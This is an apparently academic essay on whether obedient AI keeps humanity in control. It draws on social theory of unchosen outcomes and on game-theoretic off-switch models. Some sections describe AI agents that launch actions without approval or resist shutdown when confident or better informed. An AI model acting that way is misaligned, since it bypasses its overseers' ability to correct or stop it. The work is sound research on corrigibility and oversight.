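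Their definition of alignment, however, concerns satisfaction, or how far a system gives humans what they want, "individually or collectively". Their sixth core claim is that if societal systems become increasingly misaligned, humans will probably end up disempowered. As a logical inference, this moves from a loss of satisfaction to a loss of control, but neither implies the other, since voters can control a parliament and hate the results, and people with no influence can live comfortably.

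On a charitable reading, the claim is causal. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as institutions need people less, they will serve people less. They also expect the companies that benefit to use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would weaken human influence further. The claim then involves no fallacy, but it depends on evidence that these causes operate as described.

Kulveit and colleagues also recognise that satisfaction and control can diverge. They use the term "relative disempowerment" for a case in which people keep substantial wealth, perhaps through owning capital or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. They would count this as an enormous loss even if the quality of life did not fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Their argument could therefore hold even if people become rich.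 Showing that an economy serves people badly would not be enough to prove it, since people might still be able to change that economy.

The British prime minister's statement of 30 November 2026 combines several readings. The Prime Minister's Office announced a core principle of human control over AI systems, which most naturally calls for individual control. One of the four guardrails Burnham proposed is close to the three tests, requiring that AI do what "we" want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The brokers meet this standard if "we" means whoever is using an AI, but probably not if it means the public.

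Burnham also wants elected governments serving the public to shape AI's future. Some people would then exercise control on behalf of everyone, which could amount to collective human control if voters can really direct and replace those governments. Read charitably, the statement contains no fallacy, because Burnham asks for both democratic direction and control over AI systems and does not infer one from the other. He also proposes an international agreement, a form of coordination that control over separate systems does not provide. The other three guardrails concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. They could all help, but none clearly deals with a market in which safe, well-tested systems produce a result their users regret.

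OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes among its "red-line principles" a commitment that humanity should be "in control of how AI is used" and of what shapes its behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). The wording suggests collective human control. The company revised the document on 29 October 2026 but left these principles unchanged, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

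Most of the Model Spec's mechanisms provide for individual control. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes how OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, refers to models "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". But there is no single human intent, and in practice a model serves the people giving it instructions.

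The revised Spec also promotes personal autonomy, since one of its five values is strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also rejects satisfaction without steering, warning in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose".

It would be a fallacy to conclude that humanity is in control just because every copy of the model follows its chain of command. OpenAI suggests this inference by placing a principle about humanity above rules about individual instructions, but does not make it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The post assigns the wider effects on society to separate work on what OpenAI calls AI resilience.

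Two details are harder to reconcile with the principle about humanity. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI gave developers broad latitude, trusting that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be "less competitive in an open market". This relies on competition, which nobody steers, to give people what they want. It may well work for chatbots, because an annoyed user can switch to another one, but competition is also why the brokers lost their review. In the 2026 edition, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI let users override its rule about controlling side effects, which previously nobody outside the company could do. The change may make little practical difference, but side effects often fall on people who gave the AI no instructions, and a user has less reason than they do to insist on the rule.

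OpenAI says its efforts to collect public feedback will "help keep humanity in control". Public comments have led to many changes in the Spec, so they give people some influence. But OpenAI staff approve the final text, and it governs only OpenAI's models. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the public wrote all of one company's rules, it would still need some way to influence what happens when that company's models interact with other companies' models.

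## Social theory of outcomes that no participant chose

Long before computers existed, social theorists wrote about results that nobody intended. Their work is useful here because the people it describes mostly get what they ask for. They save the share of income they meant to save, or move to the house they picked, but their combined actions have effects they didn't expect. Much of the theory would still apply if each person handed these choices to an AI that carried them out faithfully.

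### Human action without human design

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He argued that the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of law and government, nor did the first man to follow a leader see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy people would later use to take his possessions. Ferguson distrusted stories about wise founders such as Romulus, because people tend to attribute later results to an earlier plan. He also observed that people who prefer to make their own plans will oppose anyone who makes plans for them.

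Ferguson's examples include bad results as well as good ones. Adam Smith's best-known example, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a good result. A merchant who invests at home for his own security and profit also enriches his country, which was "no part of his intention".

In *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek called such results spontaneous orders and gave language, money and the division of labour as examples. He compared them to crystals. A chemist cannot build a crystal by placing each molecule, but can create the conditions in which one forms, without controlling where any particular molecule ends up. Likewise, Hayek thought, people can control the general character of a spontaneous order but not its details, and the resulting order is far more complex than anyone could arrange by hand.

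Hayek's argument is a serious challenge to anyone who treats a lack of control as a loss. If he is right, trying to steer every detail of an economy would make it worse, and control over the general rules may be all the control worth having. But he thought that whether a spontaneous order is beneficial depends on morals and law. Most people try to earn an income, for example, which gives society some order but not necessarily a good one. Some of the necessary rules have to be enforced, because each person would gain by ignoring them. One such rule would be that every freight broker must have staff review its contracts, and a lawmaker could use obedient AI to enforce it.

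### Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why deliberate actions have results that people do not expect. He warned that it can be hard to establish afterwards what someone intended, as when a rider falls off his horse and says he was simply dismounting. Merton listed five sources of unanticipated consequences, and for each we can ask what would happen if everybody had a competent and perfectly obedient AI.

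Ignorance is the most obvious source of such outcomes. Merton did not think people could eliminate it through study, because the same act can have many different consequences, and investigating them takes time and energy that people need for other things. Competent AI would greatly reduce the time and energy required. A shopkeeper could find out in minutes what happened when similar shops cut their prices. But the result of a price cut also depends on what the rival shops' AIs will do, which their owners have good reason to keep secret. If those AIs also change prices every few minutes, the shopkeeper has more to find out. So people with AI would probably know much more about the world but find one another harder to predict.

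People also make errors, and a common one, according to Merton, is to assume that an action will work again because it worked before, even though circumstances have changed. A competent AI should make fewer such mistakes and could point out its principal's, although an obedient one will still carry out a mistaken instruction if the principal insists. The remaining errors might be more dangerous because more people would make the same ones. If a thousand investors each misjudge a company in their own way, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if they all consult the same model, they may err in the same direction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) similarly argues that a small defect in a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses, can spread to everything built on it.

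Merton's third source is the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting an immediate result so much that one ignores what else will follow. He thought someone could pursue an interest rationally and still find that the action affects other things they care about. Obedient AI does not remove this source, because the principal asked for the immediate result, and may strengthen it by making that result quicker and easier to get. An assistant could describe the long-term harms, but if it refused to act because of them, it would be overruling its principal.

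People acting on basic values do not weigh the consequences because they believe the act itself is right. Merton took his example from Max Weber's work on Protestantism. Ascetic Protestants worked hard and consumed little out of religious duty, so they grew rich, and their wealth then undermined their asceticism. An intent-aligned AI would not change this. It would help people live by their values, perhaps more thoroughly than they could alone, and the side effects might arrive sooner. An AI aligned with people's interests instead of their intentions might try to steer them away from such results, but many people would find that paternalistic.

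The last source is public predictions that defeat themselves. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and that the masses would grow poorer. Merton argued that socialists who preached this helped to spread labour organisation, which then slowed the process Marx had described. AI would probably add to this effect, because people would have more predictions and more reason to act on them. If ten thousand drivers learn from their phones that a side street is empty, enough of them may take it to fill it. Predictions can also bring about what they predict. Kolt and colleagues note that algorithms that forecast house prices can influence those prices, which then feed into later forecasts. Some self-defeating predictions are welcome. Davidson hopes that truthful AI advisers will warn leaders about a coming catastrophe, and such a warning would defeat itself if the leaders then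 prevented the catastrophe.

Competent AI seems likely to reduce ignorance and error in many ordinary decisions, leave values and short-term interests roughly as they are, and make predictions more disruptive. This is a judgement about tendencies that Merton gave no way to measure.

Merton's list also leaves out outcomes that everyone foresees but nobody chooses, because he was writing about consequences that people do not anticipate. The crews in an overfished sea may all know that the fish are running out, but each crew also knows that other boats will catch whatever it leaves. An adviser's accurate predictions would therefore not be enough to save the fish.

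### The paradox of thrift

The paradox of thrift is an economic example of the same problem. If everyone tries to save more, total income may fall so far that they end up saving no more than before. John Maynard Keynes made the idea famous in the 1930s.

Suppose an economy has no government or foreign trade. People either spend their income on consumption or save it, and businesses invest a fixed 20 a year in things like machines and buildings. Let Y be total income and s the share of it that people save. Income comes from what people and businesses spend, so:

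Y = (1 − s)Y + 20

This simplifies to sY = 20, or Y = 20/s. Income settles at the level where people save as much as businesses invest.

| | Saving rate 20% | Saving rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 / 0.20 = 100 | 20 / 0.25 = 80 |
| Total saving | 20 | 20 |
| Consumption | 80 | 60 |

Income falls in steps. When people first raise their saving rate to 25%, they consume 75 out of their income of 100. Businesses invest 20 as before, so total spending falls to 95, and total income falls with it. People then consume 75% of 95, which brings income down to 91.25. The next step takes it to about 88.4, and the steps get smaller as income approaches 80. At that level, people consume a quarter less than they did originally and save no more.

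If only one household in a million saves a quarter of its income, it has almost no effect on anyone else's income, so it does save more. The households as a group do not save more when they all try this.

Suppose that every household tells an AI that manages its money to save 25% of its income, and each AI does so perfectly. The households would still be poorer, and better advice to each of them wouldn't help much. If one average household alone went back to saving 20%, it would save 16 of its new income of 80 instead of saving 20, which would do almost nothing to revive the economy. AI could even speed up the fall in income if millions of assistants reacted to the same bad news on the same day.

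The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that investment stays at 20. If the extra saving lowered interest rates and businesses borrowed enough to invest 25, income would remain at 100 and saving would rise to 25, as households wanted. Economists therefore see the paradox mainly as a danger in a slump, when businesses may not want to invest more however cheaply they can borrow. A well-known remedy is for a government to borrow 5 and spend it, which would return income to 25/0.25, or 100. No single household chooses the fall in income or can change it, but people can foresee it with simple arithmetic and correct it through a government.

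### Emergence

Emergence occurs when parts interact to give the whole properties that the parts lack. Writers on AI use the word often, and it can make unchosen outcomes sound more mysterious than they are.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the world. One of his examples compares molecules of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid of four atoms that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The same laws govern all of these molecules, but a physicist who expected sugar to behave like a large ammonia molecule would be wrong. Superconductivity, in which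 a material carries electricity without resistance, took physicists 30 years to explain after they had every fundamental law they needed.

By analogy, someone might know exactly how each AI responds to its principal and still not know what a million of them would do together. Anderson himself, though, thought there might be no useful parallel between complexity in physics and in culture, except that it is generally easier to take a system apart than to work out the whole from its parts.

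The philosopher Mark Bedau gives a more exact definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules governing the parts and the conditions outside the system, but can be derived from them only by simulation, that is, by working through what happens step by step.

Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell on a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that glide across the grid. The only known way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run the game. Running it showed that the pattern settles down after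 1,103 steps.

Under Bedau's definition of weak emergence, even a being that could calculate as fast as it liked would have to simulate a system step by step to derive the outcome. Weak emergence involves only the parts and their interactions. In strong emergence, the whole has a causal power of its own that does not work through its parts, an idea Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic". Critics of the inference from obedient AI to human control need only weak emergence for their argument.

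If large-scale outcomes of AI are weakly emergent, there is a limit to how early people can learn that something is going wrong. Powerful AI would be good at running simulations, which is a point in favour of Davidson's advisers. But a useful simulation of an economy would have to include the other AIs, their owners' private plans, and everyone's reactions to its results.

Emergence differs from loss of control. A gardener cannot predict the position of every branch but can prune the tree. The paradox of thrift, by contrast, is easy to predict, but no single household can prevent it. Evidence that AI systems together behave unpredictably would therefore not settle whether humans could steer them.

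### Granovetter's riot

Small differences between people can also have large effects on what a group does. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices between two options where the appeal of each depends on how many others choose it. His main example is joining a riot, which is less likely to lead to arrest when the crowd is big. A person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined before that person will.

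In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

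Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming "a crowd of radicals" for the first event and praising the "solid citizens" who stood by during the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

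The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or less, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of people are rioting now, everyone whose threshold is 60% or lower will riot at the next step. The riot stops growing when it reaches a level r at which F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, equals r.

The result also holds when the thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are, is just over 12, about six people riot. When it is very slightly larger, nearly everyone does, even though the average willingness to riot is the same.

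The ten freight brokers could work the same way. Suppose one owner will drop the contract review whatever the others do, another will drop it once one rival has, and so on up to the last owner, who will drop it only after all nine rivals have. All ten firms then drop the review. If the second owner had waited for two rivals instead of one, nine firms would have kept it. Every AI follows its owner's instructions in both cases, so obedience cannot explain the difference.

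Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's original article included no empirical test. They also dropped his assumption that people act at exactly their thresholds, since real people sometimes join too early or hesitate too long. In their model, each person's probability of joining rises as the number of participants approaches and passes that person's threshold, and people can drop out again. A small amount of randomness made the crowd more predictable, because a cascade no longer stopped for good at every small gap between thresholds. Occasionally someone started a riot by mistake in a crowd that had no natural instigator.

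An obedient AI told to act when exactly two rivals have acted would resemble Granovetter's exact rioters more than Macy and Evtushenko's hesitant ones. Replacing people with perfectly reliable agents could therefore make collective outcomes more sensitive to who happens to be in the group. This is speculative, because present AI models are themselves somewhat random and the simulations included no AI systems.

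### Schelling's neighbourhoods

In Granovetter's model, a group can tip either way. The economist Thomas Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, described a process that tends to go in one direction, towards much more separation than anyone asked for. He worked it out by hand with two kinds of counter on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. Each counter represents a household of one of two colours. Schelling placed 138 of them at random, in about equal numbers, and left the other 70 squares empty. The households then follow a simple rule:

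1. A household's neighbours are those on the eight squares around it.
2. It is content if at least half of its neighbours are its own colour.
3. If it is not content, it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be.
4. The moves continue until every household is content.

At the start, 43 households were discontented. On average, about half of a household's neighbours were its own colour, as expected from a random arrangement. By the end of one typical run, that share had risen to about four-fifths for one colour and five-sixths for the other. The number of households with no neighbours of the other colour rose from 13 to 54. When Schelling made the moves in a different order, the share was about nine-tenths.

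The households had asked only that half their neighbours be like them, and a fully mixed arrangement like the squares of a chessboard would have satisfied them all. Separation grows because each household that leaves takes away a similar neighbour from others of its colour, and some of them become discontented and move too. The preferences still matter a lot, since segregation was slight when households demanded that only about a third of their neighbours be like them and rose steeply as the demand went from about 35% to 50%.

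This outcome can be bad even though every household ends up content, because the rule specifies only the least that each household will accept. Any households that would also have liked a mixed area can no longer find one, and no household can create one by moving. In Schelling's words, "'Freedom of choice' is sometimes nothing more than the lack of enforceable contract." AI house-hunting agents that followed this rule for their clients would produce the same map.

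Schelling also found that restricting people's movement can serve them better than letting them move freely, because the restriction can substitute for an agreement they have no way to make. In a version of his model where households stand in a line, members of a small minority may have to travel far to find enough neighbours like themselves. He limited how far they could go and let them settle for a nearby spot with slightly fewer such neighbours than they wanted. Small clusters then grew around these spots, and everyone ended up with the neighbours they wanted after a shorter journey.

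Schelling's model is a poor guide to how real segregation arose. Schelling himself wrote that individual preferences might rank only third among its causes, after organised discrimination and economic inequality. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, praises the model as a beautiful account of how individual actions can produce what nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

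### What the models establish

In these models, outcomes depend on how people interact as well as on what they want. Two almost identical crowds can behave in completely different ways, and mild preferences can produce sharp divisions. The inference from obedient AI to human control could therefore fail through ordinary processes such as imitation and moving house.

Granovetter's and Schelling's models don't show how often groups produce outcomes that no member chose. The two men picked their numbers to make a point, and with other numbers their groups behave much as one would guess from the members' wishes. The models also don't show that AI makes such outcomes more likely.

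The people in these models are also less capable than those that defenders of human control have in mind. Schelling's households never consider what others will do next, and Granovetter's rioters cannot meet beforehand and agree to go home. Davidson's leaders can anticipate others and make agreements with them, and they have excellent advice. Game theory studies what happens when agents anticipate one another, and it is not obvious that foresight always helps. For example, it does not help a household acting alone in the paradox of thrift.

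Unchosen outcomes need not last. Schelling mentions daylight saving time, a simple rule that shifts everybody's schedule at once, although few people would get up an hour earlier on their own. Such cases suggest that changing an unchosen outcome often depends on whether somebody can set a rule for the whole group.

Granovetter and Schelling both stress that one cannot infer people's motives from what a group does. The same caution applies to critics of AI, because a harmful result involving many AI systems, such as a market crash, would not prove that any of them was misaligned. Investigators who assumed it did might spend months looking for a faulty model instead of examining the trading rules.

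### Complexity science and AI governance

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should treat AI as a complex system, whose many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to predict. They are especially concerned about cascades, in which one failure causes others. For example, a power cut can bring down the internet, and that outage can cause further power cuts. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the worst effects of a complex system may not be foreseeable.

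Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators be able to act early, because they think the case for strong intervention in AI may weaken with time, as it does for a lockdown in a pandemic. A lockdown does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know the least about it. This argument is reasonable if the harm from AI spreads like a disease, but the pandemic comparison doesn't show whether it does. If it doesn't, regulators who act on little information may regulate the wrong thing.

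Kolt and colleagues also recommend that oversight work at the scale of what it oversees. Because people cannot check millions of fast interactions, they accept that some oversight may have to be automatic, despite its shortcomings. That would add more AI systems, and someone would need to find out how these overseers interact with everything else. Kolt and colleagues warn of new feedback loops when AI models evaluate other models' safety.

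Regulation can itself have unintended consequences. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies and users adapt to each new rule, which changes what the rule does in practice, so a lot of compliance work may achieve very little. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) finds that formal rules may likewise lead AI agents to organise in ways the designers did not intend. It also warns that institutions that make a group of agents more capable do not necessarily direct it towards good ends. Kolt and colleagues propose to keep revising the rules as new information comes in, and to avoid very detailed rules that try to cover every possibility. This is fairly close to Hayek's view that people can shape the general character of an order but not its details, although he was more hopeful about leaving such orders alone.

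Who is connected to whom also matters. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), more connections among AI agents help them coordinate quickly and correct themselves as a group, but also let problems spread faster. No arrangement is best for both coordination and containment. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses methods from physics to argue that agents that copy the majority can get stuck in a bad state even if each is aligned by itself. This resembles Granovetter's cascade, although Großmann's caveat about how well aligned the agents in such studies really were applies here too.

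*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives a more practical example. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices are supposed to combine what all of them know. If AI agents do the betting, they may follow the early bets and drown out minority views, even though each is competently serving its user. The platform could delay revealing the total bets on each side, or reward agents that bring different information. Either remedy could be applied without changing the agents or their users' wishes, but only by someone who can change the rules for everyone in the market. A platform's owner can do that, but no one owns the economy as a whole, and a government's rules usually apply only within its borders.

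## Game-theoretic models of agents that each defer to a human

Game theory can model agents that anticipate one another, which Granovetter's rioters and Schelling's households do not. Researchers have used it to study when an AI would let a human switch it off, and whether several AIs that would each allow this when alone would still allow it when together.

### One agent and an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximize value for the human but is unsure what U is.

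Suppose the robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will approve the action when it is worth 10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Waiting is better, even though the action has a positive average value, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad.

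If the robot is certain what U is, the human's decision gives it no new information, and any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off as a fine balance.

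Even careful adults make mistakes, so the robot has to allow for some error. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly how much. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic the human is. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, but an action worth 1 only about 73% of the time. The robot then waits if and only if:

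|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 4/2, or 2. A robot that expects the action to be worth 1.5 waits for approval, one that expects 3 acts without it, and one that expects −3 switches itself off. If β rises to 2, the limit falls to 1, and the robot that expects 1.5 also acts without approval.

The people who oversee AI may well become more erratic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they need to spot mistakes. In the model, a more erratic human gives the robot less reason to wait. The model fits this case imperfectly, because its human errs in both directions, while a tired reviewer mostly approves too much. If the human approved everything, the robot would end up acting whether or not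 it waited, so the off switch would protect nobody.

The argument also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on where an agent gets its information as well as on how uncertain it is. In a version of the game by Garber and colleagues, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), even an aligned agent may resist shutdown because it knows something the human does not.

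Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that, at the most extreme, the two players could stand for the human race and "the sum total of all AI systems". They mention this interpretation only in passing, and they leave the effect of adding a second human to future work. The interpretation assumes that all AI systems act as one agent and all humans as one person, and critics of the inference from obedient AI to human control reject that assumption.

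### Several agents

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents overseen by one human. Each agent can act, wait or switch itself off, and all choose at the same time without communicating. They receive the same payoff as the human but may have different beliefs about what it will be.

The definitions rely on the idea of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off when all the other agents are off. A group is corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to wait and if, in every Nash equilibrium, each agent would do at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else. (Agrawal and colleagues count only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random.)

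Whether a group of individually corrigible agents is corrigible depends on how their actions combine. Let u₁ be the value if only agent 1 acts, and u₂ the value if only agent 2 acts. The composition function f(u₁, u₂) gives the value if both act.

If f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, agents that are each corrigible alone remain corrigible together. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it cannot change which option is best. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents and for practically any beliefs.

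A small departure from simple addition can change the result. Suppose that σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5, and that acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait if it is alone. But if the other agent acts, the first agent's action would add 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts too. In general, an agent's decision depends on how much its action would add to the value of the other agent's action, or f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

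Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a firm where two agents each run an advertising campaign and a single manager can stop either campaign. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of a fixed budget and campaign 2 gets 60%, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, and σ and β are again 1. Either agent would wait if it were alone, because 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5. With both present, in the only equilibrium, both launch without permission.

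This happens because each agent's launch would now take money away from a campaign that the agent expects to fail. If campaign 2 is going ahead, agent 1 estimates that launching campaign 1 would add about 0.38. The limit has fallen to 0.16, because only 40% of the budget is at stake and the manager's judgement is worth less. By their own estimates, the agents end up with −0.10 and 0.10, but they would have had 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

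These agents disagree only about the facts. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) likewise point out in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* that agents who share all of a human's goals can come into conflict if they hold different beliefs about those goals. When each agent expects the same of both campaigns, the failures that Agrawal and colleagues plot are milder. Either an agent switches itself off instead of waiting, or there is no equilibrium. If the agents knew every value and the human never erred, waiting would be at least as good as any other action, whatever the composition function.

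An agent in these models defers only when it expects to gain by deferring, so someone could fairly object that it was never really corrigible. *The Oversight Game* mentions a different design by Nayebi, which ranks an agent's objectives in strict order and does not rely on uncertainty about what humans want. An agent that ranked accepting correction above everything else would presumably wait regardless of what the other agents did. The advertising example is therefore a good reason not to test AI systems only one at a time, but it does not show humans losing control while every AI obeys.

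### Two countries in a crisis

An earlier version of the paper has an example with two principals. Two countries each have an AI that watches for cyberattacks, and both AIs detect a flaw in the undersea cable network that threatens critical infrastructure. Each AI can respond at once, which is risky, or wait for its own government's approval. Agrawal and colleagues assign these payoffs, with the row country's payoff first:

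| | Rival waits | Rival acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| **Act** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each AI can also switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. If the rival is off, waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4, so both AIs are individually corrigible. If both are running, both waiting is an equilibrium, since a country that acted alone would get 4 instead of 6. Both acting is also an equilibrium, since a country that waited alone would get 2 instead of 3.

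What an AI should do depends on p, the probability that its rival will act. Waiting pays 2p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 4p. Acting pays 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p. Acting is therefore better only if:

4 − p > 6 − 4p, which means p > 2/3

An AI that thinks its rival is equally likely to wait or act should wait, because waiting yields 4 on average and acting yields 3.5. Mutual waiting is also the best outcome for both countries. Agrawal and colleagues still count this pair of AIs as incorrigible, because one bad equilibrium is enough under their definition. Dable-Heath and colleagues would agree, since they call a game corrigible only if its single equilibrium is for both agents to defer. These strict definitions suit someone who wants a guarantee, but they don't measure how likely the bad equilibrium is. With these numbers, it seems less likely than mutual waiting.

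That conclusion depends on the numbers, which are invented. If the payoff for waiting while the rival acted were 0 instead of 2, acting would be better whenever p was above 2/5, so an AI with no idea what its rival would do should act. Agrawal and colleagues also suppose that developers make conservative assumptions about adversaries. Those assumptions could push an AI's estimate of p above 2/3 even if the rival meant to wait.

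The countries can still do a lot to help themselves. If each government convinced the other that its AI would wait, neither would gain by breaking its word. A hotline or an inspection might provide the reassurance they need.

### Dropping human review

Reassurance would not be enough for the ten freight brokers who all dropped their contract reviews. To see why, take just two firms and suppose that their payoffs are:

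| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Drop review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, but both do worse if both make it than if neither does. If the rival keeps its review, an owner gets 4 by dropping theirs and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its review, the owner gets 2 by dropping theirs and 1 by keeping it. Dropping the review is better by 1 in both cases, so an owner gains by dropping it whatever they expect the rival to do, even if they fully believe the rival's promise to keep its review.

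Both owners therefore tell their AIs to sign contracts without review, and both AIs do so. Each firm gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3. The AIs would bring back the review or shut down if their owners told them to, but neither owner has a reason to do that. The off-switch game models whether an AI would let its principal step in. Both AIs here would, but that does not change the outcome.

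The firms might do better if they competed year after year and could see whether the other still had a review. Each could keep its own for as long as the other did. A firm that dropped its review would then gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so firms that cared enough about the future would keep their reviews. This depends on each firm noticing when its rival drops its review, which may be hard from outside the company.

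*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a similar dilemma on a larger scale. The chief strategy officer of one of two dominant AI platforms must choose between phasing in automation with protections for workers and automating fully as fast as possible. If only one platform chooses full automation, it could dominate the market, and its rival will lose clients.

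### Where the fault lies

Each owner in the review dilemma chooses sensibly and each AI obeys, so it is not obvious what to blame for the result.

If each owner cared as much about the other firm's payoff as about their own, both would keep the review, because the firms get 6 in total if both keep it, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. If only one owner cared this much, the selfish rival would still drop its review, and the considerate owner's firm would get 1.

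Blaming the AIs is harder. An AI could refuse to work without human review, but its owner's firm would then also get a payoff of 1 unless the rival's AI refused as well. Refusing would also defy its principal's wishes, so anyone who thinks the AIs should have refused is asking for something other than intent alignment.

Changing the rules can work without changing the owners or the AIs. If a regulator fined a firm 2 for dropping its review, the owner's payoff from dropping it would be 2 if the rival kept its review and 0 if the rival did not. The payoffs from keeping it would be 3 and 1, so both owners would keep their reviews out of self-interest. It therefore seems best to blame the structure of the game, although people who could have changed that structure are still responsible for it.

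*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each person delegates to one AI agent. It separates problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. In one example, two driverless cars choose between a scenic road worth 2 and a motorway worth 6, but congestion reduces the motorway's value to 3 if both take it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If one had taken the scenic road, the average would have been 4.

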